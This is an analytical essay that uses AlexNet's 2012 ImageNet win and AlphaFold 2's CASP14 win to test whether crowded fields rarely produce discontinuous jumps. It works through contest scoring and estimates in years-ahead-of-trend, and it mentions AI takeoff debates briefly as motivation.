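# Large jumps in crowded machine learning fields: AlexNet at ImageNet 2012 and AlphaFold 2 at CASP14

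## The two contests and the few-competitors hypothesis

AlexNet and AlphaFold 2 are neural networks, programs that learn from examples rather than follow hand-written rules. Each won a scientific contest by an unusually wide margin. AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), in which programs label photographs. AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 round of CASP, in which research groups predict the shapes of proteins. Both wins bear on the few-competitors hypothesis, which holds that abrupt jumps in a technology are more likely where few groups work on it or investment is small, and rare where many groups compete.

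According to the few-competitors hypothesis, a lone team in a neglected area can far surpass everyone else's best result, but a team in a crowded field usually can't, because its rivals will already have made most of the easy improvements. A crowded field is one in which many groups are trying to improve the same measure of performance.

People care about this hypothesis mainly because of technologies that many groups are pursuing. If it is right, next year's version of such a technology will probably be only somewhat better than this year's, and outsiders can plan on that. If it is wrong, heavy competition doesn't make a sudden leap less likely. The question comes up most often about artificial intelligence. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) describes a long-running argument over whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, will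 look more like "a breakthrough within a small group" or a continuous acceleration. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the research group AI Impacts searched past technologies for sudden jumps. It said that advanced AI that arrives in one large jump is arguably more likely to shift power, come sooner than predicted and be dangerous. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), cites that investigation as evidence that the base rate of such jumps in AI is relatively low.

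### Labelling photographs

Image classification means naming what a photograph shows. The ILSVRC began in 2010 and made this task a yearly test with fixed rules. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes those rules. The organisers chose 1,000 categories, including bananas, container ships and individual breeds of dog. They collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to label them. Each team received more than a million labelled images for training. It then ran its program on a set of new images and sent the answers to a server. The organisers withheld the labels for these test images and announced the results at the end, so no team could adjust its program to fit the answers.

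Scoring needed some thought, because each photograph carried only one official label. Take a picture that contains a strawberry and an apple, and suppose that its label is "strawberry". A program that answers "apple" has made no real mistake, but a strict marker would fail it. Labelling every object in a million pictures would have cost too much, so the organisers let a program give five answers per image instead. "Apple, fig, strawberry, lemon, pomegranate" counts as correct for this picture, and any five answers without "strawberry" count as wrong. The top-5 error is the share of test images that a program gets wrong under this rule:

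top-5 error = (images whose correct label is not among the five answers) ÷ (all test images)

Blind guessing would give an error of 99.5%, since five guesses cover 5 of the 1,000 categories. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a small, unsystematic trial in which five untrained people did the same task with no time limit. Their median error was 19%. In a test by Russakovsky and colleagues, two people first practised on several hundred images, and the better of the two had an error of 5.1%.

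Allowing five answers instead of one seems to have made little difference to who won. In the early rounds the organisers also computed the error for a single answer, and a third measure that penalised mistaking a dog for a container ship more than mistaking it for another breed. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error.

### Learned and hand-designed features

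A program receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, with one number each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. If a strawberry in the photograph moves slightly to the left, many of those numbers change while the right answer stays the same. The program therefore needs a description of the image that changes less than the raw pixel values do.

Before 2012 the strongest ILSVRC teams designed that description by hand. Their programs first computed hand-designed features, which are image descriptions that researchers specify in advance. A widely used one, SIFT, records the directions in which brightness changes within small patches of the picture. Another technique, the Fisher vector, combines the descriptions of many patches into one long list of numbers. In the second stage, a fairly simple classifier learned from the labelled examples how much weight to give each number for each category.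 The programs learned from data only in this second stage, so if the features left out the texture that distinguishes two breeds of dog, training could not recover it.

A neural network learns the description too. It is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations containing adjustable numbers called weights, of which AlexNet had about 60 million. The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are no better than guesses. For each labelled image, the training program compares the network's output with the correct label, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. After a very large number of these corrections, the early operations typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and the later ones to textures and parts of objects.

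Researchers still make many decisions, above all about how the operations connect. AlexNet is a convolutional network, which applies the same small learned filters across the whole image. A filter that detects an edge in one corner therefore works in every other corner, and the network doesn't have to learn to recognize a strawberry separately at each position. This differs from hand-designed features only in degree, but the difference is large, because the network learns from data which features to detect.

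### Predicting protein structures

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, of which living things mostly use twenty kinds. The order of the amino acids is the protein's sequence. In the cell the chain folds up, usually into a compact shape, and the three-dimensional arrangement of its atoms is the protein's structure. Biologists and drug designers want to know the structure because it largely determines what the protein can do, such as which molecules it can bind to. Reading a sequence is cheap, but finding a structure by experiment, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can be slow and sometimes fails. The Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a blog post by a doctoral student who attended the 2020 conference, mentions a laboratory that had worked on one membrane protein for about two years.

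Calculating the structure from the sequence is an obvious alternative, but people failed at it for about fifty years, partly because there are so many possible shapes. If each link in a chain of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have 3^100 shapes, or about 5 followed by 47 zeros. In 1968 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal argued from such numbers that a protein must follow a specific pathway to its final shape, since it could never try them all. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, call the argument fallacious because energy falls progressively as the chain folds, which guides it, and local constraints rule out many of the shapes. That explains how a protein folds but doesn't give programmers a method for calculating its structure. Simulations that try to improve a nearly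 correct structure tend to get stuck behind small energy barriers, and amino acids far apart along the chain can end up touching, so a mistake in one place may spoil the rest.

Evolutionarily related proteins tend to have similar structures. If a laboratory has already solved the structure of a protein's relative, a program can copy that structure and adjust it. CASP's organisers sort their test proteins by how much known structures can help in this way. The hardest are free-modelling targets, which have no detectable relation to any known structure.

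CASP stands for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, and it has run every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved but not published, or are about to solve, and send out only the sequences. Research groups typically have three weeks to return their predicted structures, which the field calls models. Fully automatic servers get 72 hours. The test is blind because the experimental structures are not yet public when the predictions come in. Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures, and the organisers make everything public. For CASP14, the 2020 round, the assessors divided the proteins into 96 separately scored pieces, each of which counts as a target.

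The main score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a predicted protein backbone matches the experimental one. The backbone is the main line of the chain, without the side chains that stick out from each amino acid. An assessor's software lays the model over the experimental structure as well as it can, and checks how far one particular carbon atom in each amino acid lies from its proper place. The score is the average of four percentages:

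GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) ÷ 4

Here P1 is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of the right position, P2 the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. The loose cutoffs give credit for a roughly correct shape and the tight ones for precision.

A model with percentages of 4, 8, 20 and 48 would score 20. More than half of its chain is over 8 ångströms out of place, so although short stretches may be right, the overall shape is almost certainly wrong and a biologist could do little with it. At 60, the chain follows the right path through space, and the model can show what family of shapes the protein belongs to, but its details are unreliable. Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider the fold usually correct from a score of 50, while the Oxford Protein Informatics Group puts the threshold at around 60. Above about 80, the model starts to place the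 side chains correctly too, which matters because they do much of a protein's chemical work.

CASP's organisers treat a model that scores above 90 as competitive with experiment in backbone accuracy. Even a perfect prediction would be unlikely to score 100, because laboratory structures contain errors of their own. At a score of 90, the typical atom is roughly 1.5 ångströms from its measured position. This kind of accuracy helped the laboratory with the troublesome membrane protein, which used AlphaFold 2's model as a starting point and solved the structure from its existing data within hours.

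### Measuring a jump

A wide winning margin is not yet a jump in the sense that matters for the hypothesis, since a field that improves quickly every year will produce wide margins as a matter of course. AI Impacts therefore compares each advance with the pace that came before it. A discontinuity, in its usage, is progress far above what extrapolating the past trend would predict, and its size is a number of years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the procedure, which comes to this:

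years ahead of trend = (gain since the last record ÷ past gain per year) − years since the last record

Suppose the best machine of some kind scores 100 points in 1990, 120 in 2000 and 160 in 2002. From 1990 to 2000, progress ran at 2 points a year. At that rate, the next 40 points would have taken 20 years. They took two, so the 2002 machine is 18 years ahead of trend. If the same score had arrived in 2020, the machine would be zero years ahead, because the field would only have caught up with its trend after a long pause. The 2002 machine would also be zero years ahead if earlier progress had been 20 points a year, because a gain of 40 points in two years would then match the trend.

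The answer depends on the shape of the trend. If we read the rise from 100 to 120 as 20% growth per decade instead of 2 points a year, the 2002 machine is only about 14 years ahead. Two earlier points are also weak evidence for any trend. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "robust" only if it clearly departs from a well-established trend, which its researchers judge case by case. The invented machine would be a poor candidate.

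AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals 100 years or more. The first nuclear weapons were about seven thousand years ahead of the earlier trend in energy released per unit weight of explosive. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead in cotton cleaned per person per day. The rating of the best chess program never jumped by more than ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018.

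### Two wins among rivals

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet in the 2012 ILSVRC under the name SuperVision. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* points out that no other team in the contest's first three years got below 25%.

In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 produced models that rivalled experiment in backbone accuracy for about two thirds of the CASP14 targets. For the hardest targets, the trend line through the best models was at a GDT_TS of about 85, compared with somewhere above 60 two years earlier.

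Six teams entered the 2012 ImageNet classification task, and 97 research groups took part in CASP14 across its various categories. If abrupt jumps are rare where many groups compete, it is puzzling that one team in each contest finished so far ahead of the rest. Whether such a lead is also a discontinuity depends on the earlier trend. AI Impacts found that AlexNet represented only three to six years of progress at the previous rate, depending on how the error is expressed, which is less than the ten years that count as a moderate discontinuity.

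## What the hypothesis predicts, and what would count against it

"Few competitors" can mean several things, and a contest that was crowded in one sense may have been nearly empty in another. The few-competitors hypothesis has at least four versions:

- On the few-teams version, jumps are more likely where few teams work on the task.
- On the little-money version, they are more likely where people have spent little on the task so far, however many of them there are.
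- On the rare-approach version, they are more likely where few groups work on the particular method that wins, even if hundreds attack the same task by other methods.
- On the neglected-measure version, they are more likely in a measure that few people are trying to improve, even inside a large and rich industry.

A field of fifty hobbyists with no budget is crowded if "neglected" means having few teams, but neglected if it means having little money. The car industry is enormous, but hardly anyone in it is trying to raise the top speed in reverse gear, so one engineer who tried could probably beat the record by a lot. The main arguments for the hypothesis also support different versions of it.

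### Why crowding should make progress smooth

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first, and the better one will be a small improvement on it. This holds only if people want the worse version enough to build it, so Christiano makes an exception for features that nobody is optimising, which can change very quickly.

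In 2021 Christiano debated the question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to arrive much more abruptly. Christiano argued that many people will pursue an obviously valuable goal, by many routes. He said that in fields with a lot of spending, most progress is gradual by most measures because the easy gains are already gone.

Christiano's example of a neglected field was the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016, and Christiano thought such fast progress was possible because people had previously invested so little in computer Go. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaGo's self-taught successor was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Go programs had previously gained about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in about five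 years, or 11 years ahead of trend. Christiano lowered the estimate to about ten years ahead to account for extra hardware and a test method that inflates strong programs' ratings.

Programmers had put far more work into chess than into Go. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* identifies a jump in chess in 2007 worth a bit over five years of progress. The contrast with Go is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but the numbers are uncertain. Christiano first estimated the Go jump at about six years. Yudkowsky also worried that someone could choose a unit in hindsight that makes progress look smooth. Christiano replied that the Go trend came from a 2014 graph, made before AlphaGo existed.

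A model by Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests why earlier spending might matter so much. Suppose that a field has about as many problems costing $1 million to $10 million as problems costing $10 million to $100 million, and so on up the scale. Suppose too that hard problems bring no more benefit on average than easy ones, and that researchers solve the easiest first. Each doubling of total spending then brings roughly the same benefit, which we can write as

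benefit of a new project = k × log₂((S + p) ÷ S)

where S is what people have spent so far, p is the cost of the new project and k is the benefit of one doubling. If the field has spent $1 million, another $1 million brings the full k. If it has spent $1 billion, the same $1 million brings 0.0014k, about 700 times less. A team can still leap ahead in the expensive field, but on this model it would have to spend about as much as everyone before it put together. The model deals in averages, though, and a single cheap idea with an enormous payoff would break the pattern.

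Carl Shulman, who also took part in the 2021 debate, argued from the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent contributions varies much less than any one of them. If a field's yearly progress is the sum of 100 independent contributions, each of which varies by about as much as its average size, a typical year will be about 10% above or below the mean. With 10,000 contributions the figure is 1%, and with six it is about 40%. Shulman claimed that this reasoning holds when thousands or millions of people contribute, because past ideas, including those in computer science, have not been concentrated enough in a few big ones to make it fail. He allowed for exceptions, including AlexNet. He thought the move of neural networks onto graphics processors, chips that do many calculations at once, was a stretch of unusually easy progress, during which a field was more likely than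 usual to pass a milestone. He still expected fields to pass most milestones outside such stretches.

In the same debate, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, described Christiano's view as predicting smooth improvement only in measures that large numbers of people are trying to improve. Her example was the Wright brothers' flight at Kitty Hawk in 1903. The height reached by an aeroplane rose abruptly from zero, but almost nobody had been trying to raise it. The cost of travelling a mile, which many people were trying to reduce, didn't change that day. She also suggested that, on this view, AlexNet resembles the Kitty Hawk flight because it was an early prototype that became important to the world only after years of further investment. That comparison is fair only if few people had been working hard on image classification scores before 2012.

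### What rivals do to the winner's lead

The law of large numbers applies to a field's total output, but a contest records its best entry, so predicting the winner's lead requires a different calculation. Suppose n teams each draw an improvement at random from the same distribution, and the largest improvement wins. We need to calculate the winner's average lead over the runner-up.

If the runner-up's improvement is y, we know only that the winner's is larger, so the expected lead is the average amount by which draws above y exceed y. Adding teams tends to raise y. Whether this narrows the lead depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very large improvements become rare.

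The normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes adult heights, has a tail that thins out so fast that the average excess over y shrinks as y rises. For example, most people over two metres tall are only just over. In an exponential distribution, the average excess is the same at every y. The Pareto distribution, which often fits the sizes of fortunes, has a much heavier tail. With an exponent of 2 and a minimum of 1, the chance that an improvement is larger than x is 1/x², and the average excess over y is y, so the winner's average lead grows as the runner-up gets stronger.

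| Distribution of improvements | Expected lead, 10 teams | Expected lead, 100 teams | Lead as share of winner's expected gain, 10 teams | The same share, 100 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (in standard deviations) | 0.54 | 0.36 | 35% | 14% |
| Exponential (in units of the mean) | 1 | 1 | 34% | 19% |
| Pareto (exponent 2, minimum 1) | 2.8 | 8.9 | 50% | 50% |

In absolute terms, then, a crowd narrows the winner's lead only if improvements are thin-tailed. The exponential distribution is the borderline case.

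The last two columns are closer to AI Impacts' measure of jumps, which is years of past progress. If every round starts from the last winner's result, the winner's expected gain is one round's ordinary progress, and the share gives the lead in rounds. (For the normal distribution, this assumes the average team makes no progress.) By this standard, crowding narrows the lead in the exponential case too. Crowding makes no difference in the Pareto case. With either ten teams or a hundred, the winner's improvement is more than three times the runner-up's in one contest out of nine.

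Adding teams shrinks the expected lead most when the field is small. If scores are drawn from a normal distribution, the lead falls from 1.13 standard deviations with two teams to 0.54 with ten, and another ninety teams only lower it to 0.36.

This illustrates a mechanism and doesn't estimate anything about ImageNet or CASP. Among other things, it leaves out the fact that real teams read each other's papers, so their results are not independent. If half of the variance in the normal draws comes from ideas that every team shares, the shared part cancels out when we subtract the runner-up's score from the winner's, and the expected lead drops by about 30%. The whole field may still jump, because a shared idea can improve every team's results at once.

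Copying also matters after the contest. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, which discusses whether one AI project could gain a decisive advantage over its rivals, imagines a leader that discovers 10% of its new ideas and takes the other 90% from public work. As public progress speeds up, the leader's advantage grows slightly when measured in ideas but shrinks dramatically when measured in time. The single-round model leaves out this effect. It also leaves out teams that see last year's winner and all switch to the same method, after which a hundred entries may amount to a handful of independent draws.

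### Effort and lumpiness

Nobody knows in advance which of these distributions a field's improvements will follow. The economist Robin Hanson calls the heavy-tailed case "lumpy". The wiki page *Lumpiness* describes a lumpy thing as one that depends on a few very important items rather than on the sum of many small ones.

One participant in the online discussion of the 2021 debate proposed a simple account in which the smoothness of progress depends on how lumpy a field's undiscovered improvements are and how much effort people put into finding them. If lumpiness stays the same, more effort makes progress smoother, but a field could be lumpy enough to jump even with trillions of dollars behind it. The participant still leaned towards smooth progress, arguing that even a brilliant insight leaves many fiddly details to work out. Progress then depends on many separate steps, so luck in any one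 of them has less effect.

This account makes the hypothesis harder to refute. If a crowded field jumps, a defender can answer that its discoveries were unusually lumpy and that it would have jumped even further with fewer teams. That may be true, and it would save the claim that crowding smooths progress, but not the forecasting rule that a crowded field is unlikely to produce a shock. An outsider using that rule would still be surprised by the jump, because they can count teams but can't easily measure lumpiness beforehand.

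Someone else in the discussion doubted that effort smooths progress at all. More researchers obviously make progress faster, but it is less clear why they would make it steadier. Perhaps the causation runs the other way. A field that offers many small, valuable improvements attracts a crowd, because the work is worthwhile and doesn't require extraordinary talent. A field that advances through a few large insights stays small, because few people can contribute. Crowded fields would then progress more smoothly even if adding researchers had no effect on smoothness.

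I find this objection hard to dismiss.

On this view, a crowd is good evidence about the kind of progress a field is making now, but poor evidence about whether a large insight is coming. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could look at fields that became crowded for some outside reason, such as a war or a new prize, and check whether their progress became steadier. Two jumps in two contests can't settle which explanation is right, but they can still count against the forecasting rule, which needs only a correlation between crowds and smooth progress, whatever its cause.

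### Criteria for the two contests

A contest can count against any version of the hypothesis only if the winner jumped ahead of the previous trend, not just well ahead of the runner-up. A reasonable standard for a clear jump is ten years ahead of trend, which is AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity. Advances of that size seem to be rare in technology generally, since AI Impacts had verified only around five when it wrote its page on AGI. A smaller jump is weaker evidence, and a result only a year or two ahead of trend is almost no evidence, because a fast-moving field could produce it by luck.

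Each version also needs a crowd, of a different kind in each case.

| Version | ImageNet 2012 counts against it if, before the win, | CASP14 counts against it if, before the win, |
|---|---|---|
| Few teams | ten or more able teams were working on classifying photographs | ten or more able teams were working on predicting protein structures |
| Little money | people had spent far more on image classification than AlexNet cost | people had spent far more on structure prediction than AlphaFold 2 cost |
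| Rare approach | many groups were already training neural networks to classify photographs | many groups were already using neural networks to predict structures |
| Neglected measure | many teams had worked for years to lower top-5 error or a similar score | many teams had worked for years to raise GDT_TS, especially on free-modelling targets |

"Counts against" here means "makes less likely". For algorithms, Christiano guessed that about 10% of progress on problems people care about comes from big jumps and the rest from fairly smooth improvement, so one jump in a crowded field is compatible with his view. Yudkowsky pointed out that even if progress is jerky, most weeks will look uneventful, so a run of quiet years is only weak support for Christiano.

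The threshold of ten teams is a judgement based on the toy model, in which most of the narrowing has happened once there are ten teams. A team should count as able only if it had a realistic chance of matching the previous best result. Entrants that rerun public software with small changes add little competition.

For the little-money version, the cost of the winning project matters as much as the field's total spending. In Cotton-Barratt's model, a project that costs as much as all earlier work combined should produce a large gain, so a jump by such a project would fit the hypothesis. A cheap project that leaps ahead in a field where others have already spent heavily would count against the hypothesis.

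The rare-approach version is the hardest to test, because any winning approach is rare if described narrowly enough. Only one team was building AlexNet, for example. The table therefore describes each approach broadly enough that rivals could have chosen it a year earlier. A result that fits this version may still count against Christiano's wider view. He expects a new approach to start out worse than the established one, and on important tasks he expects people to notice it and invest heavily well before it overtakes. If hardly anyone had been using neural networks on photographs and they had suddenly won by ten years' worth of progress, the result would fit the rare-approach version but contradict his expectation of an early warning. Christiano did mention an exception, a large private project that works for years without publishing, so that its staff see steady improvement while outsiders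 see a leap. Whether a defender may fall back on the rare-approach version when the task itself was crowded is a dispute about where the field's boundary lies.

AI Impacts applies something like the neglected-measure test to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned several board games. It would think further jumps in AI more likely if AlphaZero made a substantial jump in playing several games with a single system, and if people had already put effort into that measure. It sets aside measures that start from zero, because the first machine of any kind is infinitely far ahead of a flat trend. It also argues that an important advance should show up in broader measures that people were already tracking. For AlexNet and AlphaFold 2, that means looking for the same improvement on other collections of photographs and on proteins that CASP's organisers didn't choose.

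## How large each jump was

The ILSVRC had run only twice before AlexNet entered, so AlexNet's jump is easy to calculate, but there are few earlier results to compare it with. CASP had run thirteen times before AlphaFold 2 won it. Scores on CASP's hardest proteins stayed flat for about a decade and then began to rise, so AlphaFold 2 was anywhere from two to more than thirty years ahead of the trend, depending on which period we extrapolate from.

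### AlexNet and a two-point trend

The best top-5 error was 28.2% in 2010, when a team led by NEC's American laboratory won, and 25.8% in 2011, when Xerox's European research centre won. In 2012 AlexNet got 16.4%, and a University of Tokyo team came second with 26.2%. Another AlexNet entry, also trained on extra photographs from the wider ImageNet collection, got 15.3%. The 16.4% result is the fairer comparison because that entry used only the training photographs that the contest gave everyone.

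AI Impacts worked out from these scores how far AlexNet was ahead of trend. The record fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet lowered it by another 9.4 points in a single year:

years ahead of trend = (9.4 ÷ 2.4) − 1 = 2.9

This treats every percentage point as equally hard to remove. AI Impacts thought that unlikely, since cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. It considered two other scales more plausible.

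On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage cuts count as equal progress. The 2011 winner cut the error by 8.5%. AlexNet cut it by 36% a year later, which is equivalent to about five successive cuts of 8.5%. At one such cut per year, AlexNet made about five years of progress in one, putting it about four years ahead of the 2011 pace.

The other scale is the reciprocal of the error rate, or the number of photographs per mistake. The best program scored 3.55 in 2010, 3.88 in 2011 and 6.10 in 2012. The second gain is nearly seven times the first, which puts AlexNet about six years ahead of the 2010–2011 pace.

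The same formula gives slightly larger answers for the version with extra training data:

| Scale | Years ahead at 16.4% error | Years ahead at 15.3% error |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3 | 3 |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 4 | 5 |
| Reciprocal of the error rate | 6 | 7 |

All six figures are below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but the threshold was harder to reach on some scales than on others. AlexNet would have needed an error rate of 13.3% to reach it on the reciprocal scale and 9.7% on the logarithmic scale. No program could have reached it on the plain error rate. Even one that labelled every photograph correctly would have been only 9.8 years ahead, because at 2.4 points a year the error rate would have fallen to zero in 2022. The plain error rate figure, the lowest of AI Impacts' three, is therefore weak evidence about whether AlexNet was a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.

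A bigger worry is that a straight line fits any two points exactly, so two points can't show how much the record normally varies from year to year. The organisers also changed some of the 1,000 categories before the 2011 contest and again before the 2012 one. If the 2011 categories were harder than the 2010 ones, the field had been improving faster than 2.4 points a year. At 3.6 points a year, for example, AlexNet is only two to four years ahead, depending on the scale. If the 2011 categories were easier, the real pace was slower and AlexNet's jump was larger.

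Luck in the choice of test photographs matters much less. The organisers measured it by rescoring the entries on repeated random samples from the 2012 test set. AlexNet's 99.9% confidence interval ran from 16.0% to 16.8%, and the Tokyo team's from 25.7% to 26.7%.

The other teams' scores are a further clue to how fast the field was moving. Three of AlexNet's rivals had entered before:

| Top-5 error of the team's best entry | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
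|---|---|---|---|
| Xerox (with partners from 2011) | 33.6% | 25.8% | 27.1% |
| University of Tokyo | 44.6% | 36.0% | 26.2% |
| University of Amsterdam | – | 31.0% | 29.6% |

Without AlexNet, the best result in 2012 would have been no better than the best in 2011. The Tokyo team had cut its error by 18 points in two years, which only brought it level with the 2011 winner. The Xerox team did slightly worse than the year before, and a team from Oxford, entering for the first time, had an error rate of 27.0%.

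The established methods may have stalled. If so, the fair estimate of the earlier pace is 2.4 points in two years rather than one, and AlexNet is about 7, 9 or 12 years ahead on the three scales. The last figure is over the threshold.

Or perhaps the rivals did improve, but the new categories were harder and hid the improvement. AlexNet was tested on the harder categories too. If the rivals had kept to the trend, AlexNet's 16.4% would correspond to roughly 14.6% on the old categories, which would put it about 4, 5 or 8 years ahead. Both explanations make the jump larger than AI Impacts' figures, and we can't tell from the scores which is right.

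A second ILSVRC task, localisation, gives a partial check. The organisers added it in 2011, and it required a program to mark where the object was as well as name it. The best error was 42.5% in 2011. In 2012 the Toronto team got 34.2%, and the runner-up, from Oxford, got 50.0%. There had been only one earlier contest, with two teams, which is too little to establish a trend. Still, the pattern is the same, since one team beat the old record by a wide margin and no other team beat it.

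### AlphaFold 2 and the other groups

AlphaFold 2's lead over its rivals is clear even without a trend line. In *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (2021), Jumper, Evans and colleagues at DeepMind report a median GDT_TS of 92.4 across all types of target. Each group could submit up to five models per target. Counting only its best model for each, AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on 58 of 92 targets and above 70 on 87.

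For each target, CASP's assessors calculate how many standard deviations a group's model lies above the average model (its z-score), and they rank the groups by the sum. AlphaFold 2's total at CASP14 was 244.0, and the next group's was 90.8. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives the totals for free-modelling targets at CASP13, in 2018, when DeepMind's first AlphaFold, a quite different program, won by 52.8 to 36.6. The ratio between first and second place rose from about 1.4 to 2.7, though the two years' totals cover different sets of targets.

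Z-scores can't measure a trend across years because they compare a group only with the others in the same year. If the other groups' models become more alike, the standard deviation shrinks and the winner's z-score rises even if its models are no better.

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who had competed at CASP13, reported in his essay *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that AlphaFold 2 had the best model for 88 of 97 targets, though it had submitted models for only 93. The first AlphaFold had been best on about a third of the targets, and before that the top groups had often been nearly tied. Kryshtafovych and colleagues count four targets on which another group got a higher GDT_TS.

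AlQuraishi also looked at backbone error, a kind of average distance between the predicted and measured positions of the protein chain. AlphaFold 2's median error was 1.6 ångströms, while the next best group's was about 4. At 4 ångströms, the predicted chain usually follows roughly the right path, but most of the fine detail is wrong.

The hard targets matter most for measuring the jump, since there was little room left to improve on the easy ones. *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets* (Kinch, Pei and colleagues, 2021) assessed 38 of them, of which 23 were free-modelling targets and 15 were borderline. AlphaFold 2's first-choice models averaged 84.6, while the best first-choice model for each target from any other group averaged 66.5. This is a stricter comparison than with the runner-up alone, because the best of the other groups can differ from target to target. The corresponding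 average for the top models at CASP13 was 62.

AlphaFold 2's lead varied a lot from protein to protein. On ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, it scored 87 and the next best model scored 43, below the level at which the overall fold is usually right. But on about 40% of the hard targets, another group came within 15% of AlphaFold 2's score.

AlphaFold 2's first place doesn't depend on the choice of score. Kinch and colleagues tried 25 scoring schemes, and the changes in ranking they describe were all below first place. Stricter measures widened the lead. On seven hard targets with especially precise experimental structures, AlphaFold 2 averaged 62.6 on a score for side-chain placement, compared with 29.8 for the next best group on each target.

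### Extending the CASP trend

To convert AlphaFold 2's score into years ahead of trend, we need to know how fast scores on hard targets had been rising before. AlQuraishi's earlier essay, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), plots the average GDT_TS of the top-ranked group on free-modelling targets at each contest. The curve was basically flat for about ten years up to CASP10, in 2012, then rose very slightly at CASP11 and steeply at CASP12, in 2016.

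AlQuraishi measured progress at CASP13 in units of the average gain per contest between CASP10 and CASP12. The runner-up improved on the previous best by almost exactly one unit, and the first AlphaFold by about 1.8. He warned readers to take the unit with "a mountainful of salt" because it rests on so few contests.

The following estimates are new and come from applying AI Impacts' formula to these published scores. One step corresponds to two years, so the first AlphaFold made 3.6 years' worth of progress in two years, which put it 1.6 years ahead of trend. AlQuraishi called this an anomalous leap but noted that the gain at CASP12 had been about as large and had produced few headlines. In *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*, Abriata and Dal Peraro, who were assessors at both contests, likewise described "2 consecutive huge transformations" in the field.

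Many CASP groups first predict which pairs of amino acids touch and then build the model from those contacts. These contact predictions also improved sharply after years of little change. For many years, according to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, about 20% of the best group's most confident contact predictions were right. The figure rose to 47% at CASP12 and 70% at CASP13.

AlQuraishi then extended the trend line, which the first AlphaFold had made steeper. The extended line reached a score of about 85 in 2022, although he saw no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas. AlphaFold 2 averaged 84.6 on the hard targets in 2020, two years ahead of this projection from results up to CASP13. It had made four years of projected progress in the two years between contests.

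AlphaFold 2's gain is harder to compare with a trend that ends at CASP12, before DeepMind took part, because the comparison requires the gain in steps and AlQuraishi didn't explain how he extended the line. AlphaFold 2 covered two of the gains he projected. If he repeated the latest gain of 1.8 steps, it added 3.6 steps. If he used the average of the three gains since CASP10, which is 1.27 steps (3.8 divided by three), it added 2.5.

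Together with the first AlphaFold's 1.8 steps, this makes either 5.4 or 4.3 steps since CASP12. The calculation for the higher figure is

years ahead of trend = (5.4 steps × 2 years per step) − 4 years = 6.8

and the lower figure gives 4.7. Both take the years since 2012 as the normal pace. If we include the flat decade before that, the field had gained only two steps in fourteen years by CASP12, so each step corresponds to seven years instead of two and the answers become far larger:

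| Stretch of history that sets the pace | Trend ends at CASP12 (2016) | Trend ends at CASP13 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| From 2012 | 5 to 7 years ahead | 2 to 4 years ahead |
| From about 2002 | 26 to 34 years ahead | 9 to 13 years ahead |

One could therefore call AlphaFold 2 a clear discontinuity by starting the trend in 2002. This choice has some justification, because a forecaster in 2012 had no reason to expect the rise. AI Impacts also looks for departures from a well-established trend, and ten flat years might seem to be one.

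But when the baseline is nearly flat, almost any improvement looks like a very large jump. The gain at CASP12, which came from academic groups, is an example. If it was about 1.8 steps, CASP11 accounts for the remaining 0.2, so the field had gained 0.2 steps in the twelve years to 2014. At that pace, the CASP12 result was more than a hundred years ahead of trend. That would put it in AI Impacts' category of large discontinuities, with nuclear weapons, which is absurd for an advance that hardly anyone outside the field noticed. AI Impacts leaves out measures that start from zero because they have a similar problem.

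John Moult, who has chaired the CASP contest since it began, described its history under the heading "Punctuated Equilibrium" in his opening slides for CASP14, *Advancing solutions to the Protein Folding Problem* (2020). The phrase comes from evolutionary biology and means long periods of little change with short bursts in between. In a field that develops this way, an average over many years describes neither the quiet periods nor the bursts, and every burst will look like a break with the past.

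The recent pace seems the better baseline for the few-competitors hypothesis, at least when the hypothesis is used for forecasting. An outsider in 2019 would have known that scores had been rising quickly for two contests, so only a gain beyond that pace would have been a surprise.

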